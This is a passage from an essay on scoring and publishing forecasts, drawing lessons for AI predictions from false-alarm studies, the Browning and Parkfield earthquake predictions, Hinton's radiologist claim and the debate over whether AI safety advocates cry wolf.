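A hundred predictions would be much more informative. If someone made fifty at each probability and got the same proportions right, a calibrated forecaster would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of doing this badly. Few people publish a hundred AI predictions in a year, so it makes sense to keep one running list from year to year.

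Even a long list can mislead if the predictions succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, five 70% predictions might all depend on a single event, such as whether a new training method works. A calibrated forecaster would then miss all five 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the predictions were independent. Forecasters can help readers by saying in advance which predictions depend on the same event.

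A score also depends on how hard the questions were. To allow for this, a forecaster can record the probabilities on Metaculus or Manifold on the day of publication and score those too. If the platform's users scored 0.30 on the same ten questions, 0.265 is a good result.

Many famous AI predictions can't get a Brier score because nobody attached a probability to them. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades such predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as a hit. If all five forecasters had privately thought the chance was 50%, they would still have got one or none right 19% of the time. The site also looks for the "loudest" predictions, so we can learn little from its results about quieter ones.

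### Whether people stop listening after a false alarm

Readers may not do this arithmetic. They may remember only that someone warned them and nothing happened, and then ignore the next warning.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this in an experiment with 354 students, who each managed a town's roads for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students got advice from a computer, which recommended salting at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of those with advice also saw the probability of freezing each night.

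The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The last two columns give the average expected cost per night of the students' decisions.

| Threshold for advising salt | False alarms | Freezing nights the advice missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
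| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Even at the best threshold, 20%, almost two-thirds of the alarms were false. Raising the threshold to 40% reduced that share only to 53%, and 11 of the 18 freezing nights then came without a warning. A forecaster who wants very few false alarms has to accept missing many real dangers.

LeClerc found a cry-wolf effect. Students who got the most false alarms trusted the advice least and generally made the worst decisions. But moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their decisions, their trust or how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability to advice given at the 20% threshold saved about $59 a night, and students followed the advice more closely. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, though that increase could be due to chance. LeClerc and his supervisor, Joslyn, published the research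 in 2015 as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*.

In another experiment with a similar choice, firm advice to take a precaution was more prone to the cry-wolf effect because it sounded more certain than it was. Giving both the advice and a probability kept most of the benefits of each.

Stating a low probability can also discourage people from taking a worthwhile precaution. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile at a 17 to 23% chance of freezing, but students who saw the probability salted less often in that range than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Readers might react the same way to a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. A forecaster who thinks 10% is high enough to justify a precaution should say so, and explain the precaution's downsides and what it could prevent.

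The students learned after each night whether the roads had frozen, and they had 60 chances to adjust. People who read AI forecasts may see one warning a year and wait a decade to find out whether it was right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to word a warning than about how long people hold a miss against the forecaster.

Field studies of tornado warnings, where the danger is real, disagree about the effect of false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29% more deaths. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto later surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's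 false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents' estimates of the rate were also unrelated to the actual rate. Deaths matter more than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons.

Faulty alarms can wear people out. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington State where the evacuation siren has gone off by mistake many times. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The residents had no way to tell a fault from a real emergency. A forecaster who gives a probability and the reasons for it at least lets readers judge whether the warning made sense.

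### The earthquake that Iben Browning predicted

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, in the first days of December 1990. He thought unusually strong tides would trigger it. Nearly all seismologists rejected the idea, according to *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993). Missouri homeowners still paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake insurance to their policies, and up to 40,000 of the state's schoolchildren missed school on 3 December. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more happened anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

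The quiet week in New Madrid was by itself weak evidence against Browning, because he had given an earthquake there only a 50% chance. He had also given roughly even chances of large earthquakes in Tokyo and near San Francisco at about the same time. If the three were independent, then by his forecasts there was about a one-in-eight chance that none would happen. The base rate was a much better reason to doubt him. If an earthquake of that size struck New Madrid once every 50 years on average, the chance of one in any particular five days would be about 1 in 3,650. Browning needed very strong evidence to raise that to 50%, and he never gave earthquake experts what he had to examine.

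Afterwards, interest in preparing for earthquakes fell quickly. State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake insurance in Missouri before the date and about 50 a day after it. Some of that fall was inevitable, since many people who wanted insurance had just bought it. Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998) reports surveys by the sociologist John Farley. In October 1990, 51% of 582 people in the region thought a damaging earthquake was "very likely" within 10 to 15 years. By February 1991, this had fallen to 34.6%. Farley's first survey took place at the height of the publicity, a year after a large earthquake near San Francisco, so people may have been returning to their usual opinions.

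After a predicted earthquake didn't happen, some people found news messages about the prediction more believable, others found them less believable, and the rest didn't change their minds (Major and Atwood, 1997, *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*).

Preparations lasted longer where rules required them. By 1998 many residents had let their emergency supplies run down, but Missouri law required earthquake drills at schools in high-risk areas, and local officials said their agencies were better prepared than in 1990. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* says people credit Browning with raising awareness in the region. The earthquake near San Francisco probably also raised awareness there.

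Spence and colleagues criticise seismologists for mostly ignoring Browning's prediction at first and hoping people would forget it. When seismologists did speak, many said that nobody can predict earthquakes but a damaging one is always possible, which people could easily take to mean that Browning might be right. People were less alarmed around Memphis, where scientists rebutted him repeatedly. AI researchers could respond just as quickly to a baseless prediction, but they would often find it harder to agree on an answer. Nearly all seismologists thought Browning was wrong, whereas AI experts disagree widely about superintelligence.

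### Parkfield, eleven years late

The Parkfield forecast came from experts, so it more closely resembles serious AI forecasting. Moderate earthquakes had struck near this small Californian town in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) fitted a straight line to the dates, leaving out 1934 because that earthquake had come about ten years early. The line put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% range of about five years either way, so they expected it before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first prediction that the national council for evaluating earthquake predictions had approved.

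The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. Its lateness shouldn't have been so surprising, since the last two gaps between earthquakes had been 12 and 32 years, and the forecast allowed at most 27 years after 1966. Bakun and Lindh had a physical explanation for why the 1934 earthquake came early, but their model didn't allow for late ones. By 1994, Roeloffs and Langbein considered the 95% estimate oversimplified.

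Scientists also gave a short-term warning at Parkfield in October 1992. After a smaller earthquake, they told the public there was a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994, *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*). No such earthquake followed, but 37% forecasts should turn out that way 63% of the time, so this was a much less serious miss than the 95% forecast.

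Bakun and Lindh shouldn't get credit for the earthquake that eventually came in September 2004. If earthquakes came at random, once every 22 years on average, there would be about a 59% chance of at least one between their forecast and that date. Jackson and Kagan (2006) make a similar argument in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*. They add that the 2004 earthquake differed from the one predicted, and that the original prediction was too vague in several respects. An AI forecaster whose predicted event comes a decade late shouldn't get credit either, even if the event otherwise matches the prediction.

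The forecast still did some good. Scientists had installed many instruments to record the earthquake, and kept them running after 1993. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) calls the 2004 earthquake the best-recorded in the world. The data helped show that a magnitude 6 earthquake can happen without detectable warning signs. William Bakun himself led the team that wrote, in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005), that reliable short-term prediction "still is not achievable".

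We know less about how the miss affected the public. California had mailed a brochure about the forecast to more than 122,000 households. Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar (1990), in *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, surveyed three nearby towns and found that between 65 and 94% of people had heard of it. About half had made some preparations. But in each town, fewer than half of them correctly remembered any given detail, such as the probability or the expected magnitude. The survey took place before the deadline, so it can't show whether people lost trust afterwards, but it suggests many would have had trouble saying exactly what the scientists got wrong.

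### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" AI would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. It also cites a projection that the supply will grow another 25.7% by 2055 without ending the shortage.

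The verdict is fair for Hinton's advice about training. Someone who began radiology training in the United States in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 or 2022 and found plenty of work. But the number of radiologists isn't a direct test of his claim that AI would do better than them. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses, so hospitals might need more of them even if AI were better at reading scans. Testing Hinton's claim about ability would have required specifying the kinds of scan, the measure of accuracy and the radiologists to compare with the AI.

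In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This correction is useful because it identifies a specific mistake, treating one part of a radiologist's job as the whole job. But nobody can check his claim about the direction without a new date. He could have said, for example, what share of routine scans he expects hospitals to read without a radiologist by the end of 2030.

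The miss didn't end Hinton's influence. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and journalists still report his warnings about AI. His critics can reasonably quote the radiologist prediction against those warnings, because it shows that he once expected a change in the workplace much too soon. But it is only one prediction, and many people have since underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### Whether AI safety advocates are crying wolf

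At a New York Times event in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the same panel, said people had feared that everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

One writer who worries about AI looked for evidence of these earlier fears. Victorian doctors had speculated that train journeys could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had protested after overhead electric cables killed people, but the writer found no credible expert who expected either technology to wipe out humanity. The writer also asked people on Twitter for specific predictions that AI would cause a catastrophe by a date that had already passed. Nobody gave a clear example, but fewer than 10,000 people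 saw the request, and many of them probably shared the writer's views.

The replies included cases that looked like false alarms. A nonprofit had proposed strict rules for AI models above a certain size, including withdrawing any that developers couldn't prove trustworthy. Companies had already released larger models without disaster. A campaign group had reportedly claimed that any model above that size risked causing human extinction. People still mock OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2 in 2019, though the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation, not the end of the world.

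Advocates can ask for a precaution without predicting a disaster, just as a council can require smoke alarms in every flat without expecting every flat to burn down. But if they don't say how likely they think the danger is, the public may understandably mistake the request for a prediction. They will lose some credibility if a rule they asked for soon looks unnecessary, even if they gave a probability.

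Roose's point about new models counts most against warnings that put the risk high. If someone gave each of ten new models an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, there was less than a 3% chance that none would cause one. Ten releases without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. If someone gave each model a 1% chance, there was about a 90% chance that none would cause a catastrophe, so the same record is only weak evidence against that estimate.

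A warning without a date or a probability can't fail this test, which is a good reason to give it less weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects superintelligence, so he can't miss a deadline and has no record on that question for others to learn from. In 2023 Hinton guessed that AI smarter than people would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say the whole range was wrong until 2043. The writer who searched for failed predictions set an earlier date, and thinks it will be fair to say that safety advocates cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035.

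Politicians may use a prediction against the people who made it before it has failed. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, whereas the leading models now had similar scores. He had a point about the competition, but in AI 2027 rapid self-improvement doesn't begin until 2027. Fifteen months after his post, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This shows that Sacks gave his verdict too early, although it isn't the runaway lead he described.

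A forecaster can't stop an official from doing this, but can publish one page that lists every prediction with its deadline and current status, so that a journalist can easily check whether a prediction is still open. When a prediction has missed, the forecaster should say so before anyone else does. An opponent who discovers an unacknowledged miss can accuse the forecaster of hiding it, which may do more damage than the miss.

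Some safety advocates suggest making fewer dated forecasts and spending the time on plans that would work if superintelligence came soon. That would give critics fewer misses to quote, but it would also give everyone else less evidence about whose judgment to trust. Advocates who ask for expensive precautions would still have to explain why the danger is near enough to justify them.

### Publishing a review

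Forecasters should set a review date when they publish their predictions. Otherwise they will be tempted to review them after a good month, or never. A few weeks after the deadline is usually best, because official figures take time to appear. AI 2027's team, for example, graded its predictions for 2025 early in 2026, when many of the scenario's larger claims were still open.

The review should cover every prediction, including void ones and those that can't be settled yet. Scores should use the probability first published. If someone said 30% in January and 90% in November, a month before the event, the January forecast scores 0.49 and the November one 0.01. Both scores are worth publishing, but only the first shows how much notice readers got.

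For each large error, the forecaster should try to find the cause. The revenue forecasts for 2025 were too low partly because of an outdated starting figure, which is easy to avoid next time. In other cases the trend changed, or the question turned out to measure something other than intended. Sometimes the forecaster made no mistake and was just unlucky. Successes need the same scrutiny, because a forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. For example, someone might predict that a bank will cut 1,000 jobs because of AI, and the bank might cut them because of a merger.

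Forecasters should keep the original text where readers can find it and add dated notes for any changes. AI Forecast Ledger does this for its own verdicts. According to its entry on Hinton, the site added the prediction on 24 June 2026, withdrew the grade a day later to check it more carefully, graded the prediction as wrong on 2 July, and confirmed the verdict with newer figures in August. Readers can see that the verdict was in doubt and what resolved the doubt.

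Forecasters should announce changes in both directions, and separate the effect of time passing from a change of mind. Maria Jensen's forecast about the banks shows why. She gave a 58% chance by the end of 2030, including 20% for 2027. If 2027 passes without the event, the chance by the end of 2030 falls to 38/80, or about 48%. Her median moves from 2030 to some later year, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. A newspaper could report that she had pushed back her forecast, much as several did with Kokotajlo's. Her review could prevent this:

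> Review, 15 January 2028. By the end of 2027, two of the five largest US banks had reported that AI handles most of their customer calls. I had given a 20% chance that a third bank would do so in 2027, and none did. My probability for the end of 2030 was 58%. It would now be 48% because 2027 has passed, but I have raised that to 54% because I had expected only one bank to get this far by now. My median is still 2030. My one mistake was to assume that banks would report the change in their annual filings. One announced it to investors in a conference call, which doesn't count under my rule. I have kept the rule for this prediction and will word the next one differently. My original forecast is below, unchanged, and I will review it again on 15 January 2029.
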